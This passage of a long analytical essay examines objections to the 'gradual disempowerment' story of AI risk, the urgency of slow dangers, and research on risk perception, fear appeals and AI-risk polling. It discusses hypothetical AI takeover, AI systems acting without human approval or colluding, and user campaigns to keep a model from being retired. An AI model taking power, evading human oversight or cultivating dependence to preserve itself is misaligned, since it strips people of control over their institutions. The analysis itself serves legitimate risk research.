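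Suppose that she values restoring human influence at 1,000 units, would lose 10 by joining, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Leaving aside the delay and the exponent, her expected gain is 0.1. She weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, so the loss counts as 22.5 and she doesn't join. Even if she overestimated her chance a hundredfold, the expected gain would be only 10, and she still wouldn't join.

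The paper also considers a sudden, permanent fall in consumption, which can make revolt possible for a limited time. A slow decline might never do so if people come to see each year's lower income as normal. That would support the gradual story. However, the same inequality makes it hard to explain why anyone joined the Luddites. It is a reason to expect less resistance than people's anger would suggest, but not a reason to expect no resistance.

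Backlash could also fail to help, or make things worse. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), frequent waves of outrage push institutions to invest in responding quickly to crises instead of understanding problems in depth, until they can react to harm but no longer prevent it. People may also protest in defence of AI. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies #Keep4o, a campaign by users who wanted to keep the model GPT-4o. It reviews earlier research on online platforms, which found that users are more likely to protest collectively when their dependence on a service makes it hard to leave. By the fifth step, when most people get their news and advice from AI, some of the largest protests might therefore be against governments that try to take it away. Jedlička also allows for this, and expects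 a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to face a bloc of "anti-AI radicals".

A writer can answer Jedlička by putting the conflict into the story, but this makes the story less ordinary. In the comments on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit used the British monarchy as an example of power that fades while its forms remain, since officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he has little say over them. Another reader objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power peacefully because they had seen what happened to the others. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be much closer to a takeover story, with a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of the rest.

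### Somebody would still be in charge

Davidson accepts more of the story than Jedlička does. He agrees that wages will disappear and that states may then have less reason to serve their citizens, but he objects that this does not lead to a separate kind of catastrophe. If AI systems don't do what the people in charge of them want, the trouble comes from misalignment, a risk that researchers were already working on. If they do, the people who own and direct them keep their power, and the result is an extreme concentration of power among humans. Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though researchers have solved alignment, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than the other two outcomes.

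He defends the second half of this argument domain by domain, and his points match the seven steps. When wages shrink at the third step, he argues, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. The fourth step may be good news, because aligned AI could govern better than selfish and incompetent people. At the fifth step, AI produces most culture, but people with money still choose what to watch and read. At the sixth, a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose everything. Because these people are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they ought to be able to reach an agreement.

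On Davidson's view, the seventh step is therefore false as written, because the votes and purchases of a small elite would still change what happens even if most people's no longer did.

His view of the fourth step has some support in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, handing over a task does not always mean giving up influence over the result, and a reader can accept every delegation in the story without accepting its ending.

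Kulveit answered that "aligned" can mean either that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, or that it does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. He thinks Davidson's argument succeeds only with the second, much more demanding meaning. A government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and the people at the top of large institutions often serve them more than they control them. Davidson asked why those people would not foresee this and change the system's goals.

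Other replies suggest that people might see the failure coming and carry on. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. Rivals must then accept similar bargains to keep up. Truthful advisers would not necessarily prevent this, since present leaders often appoint bad advisers or ignore good ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post calls this a law of "Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise.

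Mowshowitz similarly argues that competition leads humans to give up control one at a time, even if AI systems are not misaligned and never disobey, revolt or collude. Owners who insist on approving each decision lose to owners who let their systems act alone. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that AI systems around the world would collude against humans and expected "checks and balances forever". Mowshowitz answers that checks and balances between AI systems need not protect humans, just as those between humans have not given monkeys what they want.

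Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. In this scenario, people increasingly prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them, they adopt beliefs that excuse the loss, and the few who object look like enemies. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely, partly because older generations would no longer die off and make way for new ideas. A co-author replied that old people's influence mostly fades long before they die.

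Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans will lose control even if alignment succeeds, because nobody has yet described in convincing detail how the most powerful people would lose it. It is weaker as a reason to dismiss the story. A nurse or a bus driver whose vote no longer counts has lost control whether an AI system or 40 billionaires now make the decisions. The two outcomes call for different remedies, and the distinction between them also affects how people report their beliefs. Another commenter on the LessWrong post put the probability of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40 per cent. Davidson would presumably attribute most of a probability like that to power concentration, so the two could disagree about the gradual failure story while expecting much the same future.

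### Another institution will step in

The third objection comes up mostly in conversation. Kulveit describes it in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post on his year and a half of discussing the idea. Each time he explained how one part of society might fail, his listeners named another part that would save it.

1. If people lose their wages, the state will redistribute money.
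2. If the state stops listening, culture and democratic institutions will correct it.
3. If culture turns against human interests, economic power or government will correct that.

Kulveit calls this a shell game, after the trick in which the pea is always under a different cup. Each answer is reasonable alone, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. Together the answers are circular, because each depends on people who are affected by AI at another step. According to the objection, officials would help stop the third step of the example, but at the fourth step they rely on AI for their rules and budgets. The public would help stop the fourth, but at the fifth step they get their information from AI. Consumers would help stop the fifth, but they lost much of their income at the third.

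The mistake is to treat these safeguards as independent. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If the safeguards all depend on society's need for human work, and fail together when that need disappears, the chance could be close to 30 per cent. A reader who considers them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the three answers and still be far too reassured.

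But the influence institutions have on one another can also work in people's favour. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, which serve humans tolerably well today, would not keep one another that way. Kulveit's argument shows that a listener should check whether an institution has the same weakness as the one it is supposed to rescue, but it doesn't show that every institution has that weakness. Someone who explained how a particular court or trade union would keep its power after people had stopped being economically useful would be addressing the problem rather than shifting it to another institution.

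Davidson's exchange with Kulveit and a co-author produced one such detail. Kulveit argued that people who live on investments or redistributed taxes instead of wages depend more heavily on the state to protect their property and pay them. Davidson replied that everything already depends on the state. The co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This example shows that a failure of the state would do more harm, but not that the state would be more likely to fail.

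### Listeners who nod and change the subject

In the same post, Kulveit describes a second habit, which he calls a flinch. When he explains how AI could make human workers less relevant to the economy, a researcher nods along but does not consider what this means for states and culture. The conversation moves instead to details of the economic model, such as whether machines will ever give better massages than people, or to a more familiar story about AI. Kulveit suspects that careers and funding play a part, because AI companies and safety researchers have built their plans around other dangers.

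If he is right, these listeners believe the steps without forming a view of the ending. But he presents this as a subjective impression from his own conversations, says his co-authors do not necessarily share it, and gives no count of how many people flinched.

Several commenters on the post offered simpler explanations. One stopped after the paper's summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. This reader expected faster AI progress, more concentrated power, and more upheaval than in the story. Another said ten minutes is a long time to spend on one of a hundred articles that might be worth reading that day. A third had enjoyed the paper, but guessed that most people neglect the idea because it seems vague, while other risks seem more obviously real and easier to work on. Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, has conceded part of this, calling gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready"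 than work on AI systems that turn against their makers.

Some evidence supports Kulveit too. One alignment researcher admitted to having plenty of ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment, and to feeling an impulse to dismiss the second problem in order to carry on with the first. This person also thought there were good grounds for carrying on, so someone can feel that impulse and still have a sound reason for the same choice. Not every reader dismisses the problem, however, and another commenter had received a link to the paper from a senior employee at a large technology company, with a message to the effect that "we are totally screwed".

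Someone could tell the two explanations apart by asking listeners, before the conversation moves on, how likely they think each step and the ending are. A listener with sound reasons should be able to point to the step where the story goes wrong. One who has flinched would accept every step and have no specific objection to the ending, but would have no estimate of its probability.

### Does the doubt only arrive later?

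Ordinary steps make the whole story somewhat more believable, but they mostly support a weaker ending than the one the storytellers intend. A reader might give each of the first five steps a probability of 0.9. Because of Jedlička's objection, she gives the sixth only 0.5, so the first six steps together have a probability of about 0.30. Because of Davidson's objection, she gives only 0.1 to a seventh step in which every human loses influence, which brings the whole story to about 0.03. If instead most people lose their influence in the seventh step, she might give it 0.8, and the whole story would have a probability of about 0.24, eight times as high.

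Some readers start doubting before the last step. Jedlička does so as soon as people have something to resist, and someone who expects another institution to step in may start at the third step. These doubts are all about whether someone would stop the process. Readers easily believe that firms will cut costs and that officials will use a convenient tool, because they have seen both. But the story also requires that no voter, court, government or billionaire manages to stop the process, and familiar office routines provide little evidence for that.

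These objections all come from academics, economists and people who argue about AI on forums, many of whom had a rival theory to defend. The public may doubt the story at other points, or may never ask who would still be in charge.

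## Urgency: why an ordinary-looking danger may not feel like an emergency

Some readers accept every step of the gradual failure story and still carry on as usual. According to the fourth premise of the claim, this is because each step looks ordinary, which makes it believable but also less alarming. Their calm is a mistake only if the danger is urgent, and people easily assume that a slow danger isn't urgent.

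### What makes a danger urgent

A danger is urgent if waiting makes it harder to avert. This is separate from how likely or how bad it is. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable eventually, but nobody needs to do anything about it this year. Urgency is also separate from dread and from nearness in time. A patient may dread tomorrow's operation even though there is nothing left for him to do about it. Few 25-year-olds fear retirement, which is four decades away, but each year without saving makes a decent pension harder to reach.

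Suppose a society faces a slow danger and a fast one. In the slow one, institutions hand their work to AI over 40 years and gradually dismiss the people who could take it back. In the fast one, an AI system tries to seize control ten years from now, the attempt lasts a week, and a good defence takes about two years to build. The table shows invented chances of averting each danger, depending on when serious work on it begins.

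| Serious work begins | Chance of averting the slow danger | Chance of averting the fast danger |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 60% |
| In 1 year | 70% | 59% |
| In 2 years | 61% | 58% |
| In 8 years | 20% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 17% | 10% |

If the society waits a year before starting, it loses 10 percentage points against the slow danger and 1 point against the fast one. The slow danger is therefore more urgent today, although it ends 30 years later. In the ninth year the fast danger becomes the more urgent one, because the society then loses 3 points against the slow danger by waiting and 40 against the fast one.

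To decide which danger to work on first, the society also needs to know how likely and how bad each one is. Suppose they would be equally bad, but the slow danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real and the fast one a 40 per cent chance. A year's delay then adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe from the slow danger, and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points to the chance of one from the fast danger. The society should still work on the slow danger first, even though it is half as likely to be real.

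People disagree about the urgency of gradual disempowerment largely because they disagree about how quickly the figures in the slow column fall. If Davidson is right that society could respond to the problems as they emerge, the figures stay high for years. Someone who thinks that workers lose their bargaining power as soon as employers can replace them would expect an early drop. Nobody has measured the rate of decline, and the society in the example would have no obvious way to notice that it was losing 10 points a year.

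People may also misjudge how much time is left because they underestimate exponential growth. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses this bias to explain why scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic to the public, but the same bias could make gradual stories seem less urgent. If 8 per cent of government decisions are made without human review and that share doubles every year, there seems to be plenty of time, but the share will reach 64 per cent in three years.

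### What frightens people

#### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of civic groups and risk experts to rate technologies and activities, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a list of characteristics. Slovic summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1987. Most of the characteristics fell into two clusters. The first, "dread", described dangers that seemed uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and unfair in whom they harmed. The second, "unknown" risk, described dangers that seemed new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. The more dread a danger aroused, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, while unfamiliarity mattered less.

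In an early survey, nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths more closely, ranked it twentieth.

The gradual failure story has few of the features associated with dread. Nobody in it has to die, and people choose most of the steps themselves as employers, officials or customers. In a takeover story, everyone can die within days. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, compares plane crashes with heart disease. People tend to fear plane crashes more because they kill many people at once in the same place, although heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more, one at a time.

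These findings support the idea that gradual stories alarm people less than takeover stories do, but they don't support the fourth premise's explanation that this is because the danger is familiar. In Slovic's surveys, how dreadful a danger seemed mattered more than how familiar it was, and people can be terrified of a familiar danger such as nuclear war. The gradual story may fail to alarm mainly because nobody dies in it. If so, a writer could make its steps much stranger without frightening anyone.

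The story also has features that should make it more frightening. Its effects are delayed and hard to see, which puts it towards the unknown end of Slovic's scale. According to Nieman Reports, people are more afraid of risks they find invisible or hard to understand, and the seventh step would seem that way to many readers. However, the people in the surveys rated named hazards, not stories, so the results do not show how much alarm a writer could add by changing one feature of a story.

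#### A culprit and a sudden change

In a 2006 newspaper essay, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that the human brain reacts strongly to threats that are intentional, offend people's morals, are imminent or develop quickly. He thought global warming had none of these features, and that Americans would have made it a national priority if a hostile dictator had been behind it. By this standard, a takeover story should provoke a strong reaction because it has an enemy with aims of its own and a sudden attack. The gradual story has managers who want to save money instead of an enemy, so it should provoke a weaker one.

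Gilbert drew on evolutionary psychology and did not report an experiment, but others have tested the part about intention. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found in 2013 that people judge the same harm to be greater when it is intentional. A gradual story could still offend people's morals even if no one in it intends to disempower humanity. A company that dismisses 5,000 people in a year of record profits will make many readers angry, even if its directors only wanted to match a rival's costs.

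*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested climate messages by randomly assigning 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage of literature. An intervention that made climate change seem closer to people's own lives raised belief in it the most, and also raised support for climate policy. The gain in belief was only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the average was already about 86, which left little room for a larger gain.

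This result complicates the fourth premise. Showing a danger in places readers know can make it feel closer, and a gradual failure story does that in its first few steps.

#### Experience

The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 2006 that global warming did not yet scare people because most knew it only from descriptions. Statistics about a distant future engage the emotions much less than a flooded kitchen does. Experience can also falsely reassure people. In research that Weber drew on, people who learned about a gamble by trying it repeatedly gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds, partly because many never saw one.

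Many readers have lived through several waves of automation at work, and elections still mattered afterwards. Suppose each wave had a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious loss of human influence. The chance of five waves passing without such a loss is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. Most people who lived through five waves would therefore have seen no such loss, and might conclude that the danger was close to zero.

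The fourth premise is right that readers stay calm because the first steps of the story resemble events they remember as harmless. But readers have different memories. A former typesetter whose trade disappeared within a decade may recognise the second step, in which rival firms replace their staff, and find it worrying.

### The same warming shown in two ways

The experiments that come closest to comparing gradual with abrupt presentation are from climate research. Grace Liu, one of the researchers, began looking for signs of climate change as a Princeton undergraduate, in a town that had no dramatic floods or wildfires. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research team's account on Springer Nature Communities, she noticed that the local lake had not frozen for several years in a row, and long-term residents told her how much they missed skating on it. Liu and three colleagues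 then tested whether people take a change more seriously when they see it as a series of yes-or-no events.

SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes the three experiments, published in 2025. In the first, 766 Americans read about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half then saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers had generated the data so that the trend was equally strong in both graphs. Participants rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.6 for the temperature graph and 7.5 for the lake graph. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

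The second experiment used real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere. The 235 participants rated the temperature graphs 6.7 on average and the lake graphs 7.8.

In the third experiment, the researchers used Townsville again and asked 392 people whether they could see a point at which the pattern changed. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73 per cent said they could, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. The data changed gradually in both graphs and had no such point. In both groups, people who perceived a turning point rated the impact of climate change higher than people who did not. The researchers suggest that the illusion of a sudden shift could explain why the lake graph had a stronger effect, though they allow that the graph may also be easier to understand or more emotionally engaging.

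These results partly support the claim, since a gradual change made less of an impression when it looked gradual, even though the underlying trend was just as strong. But the smooth curve still made an impression, with an average rating well above the middle of the scale.

The experiment also separates being ordinary from being gradual, which the claim treats as one quality. A lake where families skate is more ordinary than an average winter temperature, which nobody has ever seen. If looking ordinary reduced concern, the lake graph should have made the weaker impression. It seems to have made the stronger one because the change it showed was abrupt, and a story can be both ordinary and abrupt. A smooth version of the AI story's seventh step would track the slowly shrinking share of government decisions that voters can influence. A yes-or-no version would record whether each election changed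 any major policy, and at some point the answers would turn to "no". Some writers build gradual stories around thresholds like this.

Liu and her colleagues measured how large people judged the impact to be, not how alarmed they felt or whether they acted. Their participants saw 80 winters on one graph, much as readers of an AI story see seven steps in one article, so neither group has time to get used to the change. People living through a slow change do. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues estimated from Twitter posts that people judge whether the weather is unusual by comparing it with the previous two to eight years, so their idea of normal shifts as the climate warms.

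A writer might try to make a gradual danger feel urgent by calling it an emergency. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* suggests that this would achieve little. Some of the 10,527 participants read that scientists agree climate change is real and caused by humans, while others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The two messages worked equally well. However, participants had probably heard climate change called a crisis many times before, and the word might have more effect on people who have never heard of gradual disempowerment.

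### Threat and efficacy

According to the fifth premise, readers act only if they believe the story and feel alarm. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed a well-known model of how people respond to alarming messages, the extended parallel process model. Under this model, people will protect themselves only if they also think they can.

In Witte's model, people first judge the threat. *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, which applies the model to patients with a sleep disorder, divides this judgment into severity (how serious the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If either seems low enough to make the threat trivial or irrelevant, people ignore the message without considering its advice. If the threat seems at least moderate, they then judge efficacy, which is whether the advice works and whether they can follow it.

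*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains that the result depends on the balance between the two judgments. People who feel threatened but see an effective response try to control the danger. For example, a smoker might book a place at a clinic. People who feel threatened and see no effective response try to control their fear instead, so the same smoker might avoid the subject or decide that the doctors are exaggerating.

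On this account, the gradual story and the takeover story could both fail to move readers. Someone who reads that firms let AI buy their office supplies may see no threat, and then even excellent remedies will make no difference. Someone who reads that a superintelligent machine may kill everyone will see the threat but may have no idea what an ordinary person can do about it. Making the gradual story more frightening would help the first reader see the threat, but it could also leave that reader with no idea how to respond.

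The comparison also depends on susceptibility, or how likely readers think a danger is to affect them. They may consider a takeover as severe as anything could be but unlikely to happen to them. They may think AI is much more likely to affect their wages, but consider that less severe. The familiar steps in a gradual story should make readers feel more susceptible.

#### How well fear works

Researchers disagree about whether efficacy is essential or only helpful. *Appeals* (2022), an encyclopedia entry on fear appeals, concludes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that fear appeals work only when people think they can do something about the threat. But one of the largest meta-analyses, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had a positive effect of about 0.29 standard deviations on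 average. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had a larger effect, but messages without one still had some effect.

These positions are easier to compare if we separate messages that omit efficacy from messages that undermine it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) make this distinction in a more recent meta-analysis, *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, using messages with no efficacy information as a baseline. Positive information increases people's confidence in the recommended action or in their own ability to take it, and negative information casts doubt on one of these. An article that describes gradual disempowerment and then stops would belong in the baseline group. Kulveit and colleagues' admission that nobody has a plan is honest, but it is negative efficacy information, and a reader who was beginning to worry may take it as a reason to think about something else.

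Most of the research on fear appeals concerns health, where one person can usually carry out the advice alone. Even in health, researchers know much more about what people think and intend than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw a flipchart without one. It is harder for a story about AI to move readers to act, because no reader can stop a government from dismissing its human experts alone.

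People also do many useful things without feeling alarmed. Parents take healthy children to be vaccinated because the appointment is in the calendar. In the study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the intervention that most increased support for climate policy asked people to write a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change now. It raised support by 2.6 points out of 100 without any description of doom. The fifth premise is therefore too strong if it means that people never act without alarm. It may still be roughly right about demanding or unusual actions, such as joining a campaign about a danger their neighbours have never heard of.

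#### Fear and dread

The kind of alarm may matter as well as the amount. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, analysed responses from 418 British participants in the same international project as the 63-country study. At the end of the survey, they rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. Support for climate policies was higher among those who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The researchers suggest that dread may be an intense form of fear that makes people defensive, as Witte's model would predict.

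This dread differs somewhat from the dread in Slovic's surveys. Slovic described dangers that people find dreadful and want governments to control. Gradidge and colleagues measured a feeling that participants had at the time, which may not have been about climate change at all. A danger could make most people demand regulation and still leave the most distressed among them unable to face the subject.

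The finding is also weak. The ten emotions and gender together accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in policy support, and neither fear nor dread predicted how much effort participants put into a dull task that earned money for planting trees. The study did not assign people to feel fear or dread, so these feelings may not have caused the differences in support. If the result holds, however, a takeover story could alarm some readers too much, while a milder story might produce a more useful level of fear.

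### Can a frightening message reduce belief?

The claim about gradual failure assumes that making a story more alarming makes it less plausible because the events become stranger. Fear might also reduce belief directly, even if the events stay the same. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer made this argument about global warming in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and that when news of a catastrophe threatens this belief, people protect it by doubting the news.

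The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates answered questions about whether people generally get what they deserve, then read a news article about global warming. Every version began with the same facts from the United Nations' climate panel, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and the rest with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly that the world is just. Those who read about solutions became less sceptical.

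In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences and then watched a video that used children in danger to represent the threat to future generations. Half of them had sentences such as "prevails justice always", which were meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. This half were more sceptical about global warming afterwards, and less willing to reduce their own emissions, than the others.

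The two articles in the first experiment differed in how frightening they were, and only one offered a solution. The students may have been reacting to the missing solution, as Witte's model would predict. According to a later paper by Willer, Feinberg and others, the original finding was that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message reduced scepticism when the problem seemed solvable and increased it when the problem seemed unsolvable.

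*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) sets out a plan to repeat the experiments with 6,860 people. Feinberg and Willer joined in questioning their own influential result, on the grounds that the samples had been too small and that public opinion had changed since 2011.

Larger studies of climate messages make a strong backfire look unlikely. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, repeated earlier experiments on three much-cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. Short messages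 typically have effects of this size, which is a reason to doubt that a single frightening article could greatly reduce belief.

One of the 11 interventions in the 63-country study tried to produce negative emotions by describing the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It did not lower average belief, and it increased the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the number of pages people completed in the tree-planting task. The interventions that reduced pages completed were the longest, so participants may have run short of time.

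The doom messages did reduce support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. This group was small in the study, where average belief was about 86 out of 100. It could be much larger for gradual disempowerment, which most people have never heard of and many would doubt. If the same pattern held for AI, a frightening version of the story might get believers to share it while making sceptics less willing to support regulation, so it would spread widely without helping the cause.

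Even a plainly told gradual story might threaten readers' belief in a just world, because its characters make sensible decisions and lose everything anyway, with no villain to punish. Readers who need to believe the world is fair could accept the fairly harmless steps and reject only the ending. They would look like readers who doubt the ending because they expect people to fight back or another institution to step in, but they would doubt it for a different reason.

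### Familiar harms are close to home

Cancer is a clear counterexample to the fourth premise's assumption that a danger becomes less alarming as it becomes more ordinary. Almost everyone knows someone who has had cancer, it usually develops slowly, and nobody intends it, yet Nieman Reports places it high among the things people dread. Heart disease is just as ordinary but frightens people less, so familiarity cannot explain the difference.

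In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues say they think familiarity can even increase concern. They rely on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they can connect it with themselves. No one has experienced swarms of tiny machines taking people apart, so a story about them remains abstract however terrible it is. But parents can easily imagine losing a child, and most workers can imagine losing a job. The paper's own tests of AI messages also suggest that familiarity can increase concern.

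If this is right, a familiar step can calm or alarm readers, depending on what it reminds them of. Readers who compare an AI purchasing agent to the software that reorders stock for a supermarket will stay calm because that software never hurt them. Readers who compare the hiring freeze in Duvenaud's account to the year their father was out of work may worry more about it than about any robot uprising. The fourth premise would then hold for steps that remind people of convenience, but not for those that remind them of loss.

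A defender of the claim could answer that these readers fear unemployment at the third step, while the story is about a permanent loss of influence at the seventh. Worry about unemployment may not lead to worry about losing influence, and could even reduce it. Weber described a "finite pool of worry", in which people who become more anxious about one risk become less anxious about others. She cited farmers in Argentina who grew less concerned about politics as they grew more concerned about the climate, although the political situation had not improved.

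Familiar harms also have familiar remedies. A reader alarmed about jobs already knows what to ask for, such as unemployment benefits, retraining or a tax on automation, so in Witte's terms efficacy is high and action is likely. A government could grant all three, and the public could reasonably feel that its alarm had worked. But benefits paid from taxes on AI profits would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their work, and the later steps of the story begin with that dependence.

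## What AI risk messages did to belief and worry

Nearly all experiments with AI risk messages have tested either an everyday harm, such as unemployment, or human extinction. We can learn a good deal from them about how people respond to each of these, but less about how people would respond to a story of gradual failure, or whether workers who fear for their jobs usually go on to fear that humans will lose control of their societies.

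### Public concern now and earlier

People who write about AI risk today address a public that is already uneasy. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans) and 8 per cent thought too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about as many people wanted the government to protect workers.

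The phrase "human control" fits both kinds of story, so someone who pictures armed robots would give the same answer as someone who pictures officials unable to write a budget without AI.

The poll also doesn't show how people rank AI against other issues, because they rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Many worried about AI, but they considered it a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two people from the foundation co-wrote.

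It is harder to say whether worry about losing control is growing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes it as steady at around 60 per cent, citing the Seismic survey among others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, apparently based on the same survey. The two figures may come from different questions.

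Older polls mostly used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* puts agreement among Americans at 59 per cent. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

Rethink Priorities found that people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction in 23.4 per cent of their explanations for disagreeing, and said that AI would stay under our control in 8.8 per cent. Both are doubts about whether the events would happen. Other people said that AI was not a threat yet but might become one, and many of them added that other dangers were closer. They rejected the idea that the problem was urgent but left open how probable it was. The reasons for disagreeing are more useful here than the totals because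 a poll that records only "disagree" combines these two groups.

### What experts believed

In August 2020, three researchers sent an online survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have happened. One was a takeover story, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Another was the gradual story in Part I of Christiano's account. The other three were Part II of his account, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

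The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". These experts knew both kinds of story well, and as a group they did not rate the gradual one as clearly more or less likely than the takeover.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

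The wording makes the comparison uneven. In the gradual scenario, humans permanently lose "some influence over the future", whereas in Part II they become extinct or lose all of it. The weaker ending should have made the gradual scenario easier to believe. On the other hand, respondents had to exclude any case that also involved a takeover, so the mixed course Duvenaud considers most likely, a gradual weakening followed by a coup, would not have counted as gradual.

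The figures are also conditional on a catastrophe. A respondent who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, and assigned 12 per cent of that to the gradual scenario, gave it an overall probability of 0.6 per cent. She could consider it as likely as a takeover and still think both very improbable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides more recent data, though on concern rather than belief. From a list of 24 AI risks, 272 experts each chose the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, at 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, perhaps the closest of the named risks to the early steps of a gradual failure story, ranked eighth. This risk ranked twentieth when experts rated how severe the risks in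 their own fields would be.

So an ordinary-looking risk attracted more concern than its severity rating would suggest, the opposite of what we would expect from the fourth premise. But different experts answered the two questions, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well. A five-year limit also excludes most of the harm a slow danger could do.

#### Readings that changed few minds

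Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading about AI risk would change experts' beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced systems might pursue the wrong goals
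- an older warning by Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned no existential risk and served as a baseline

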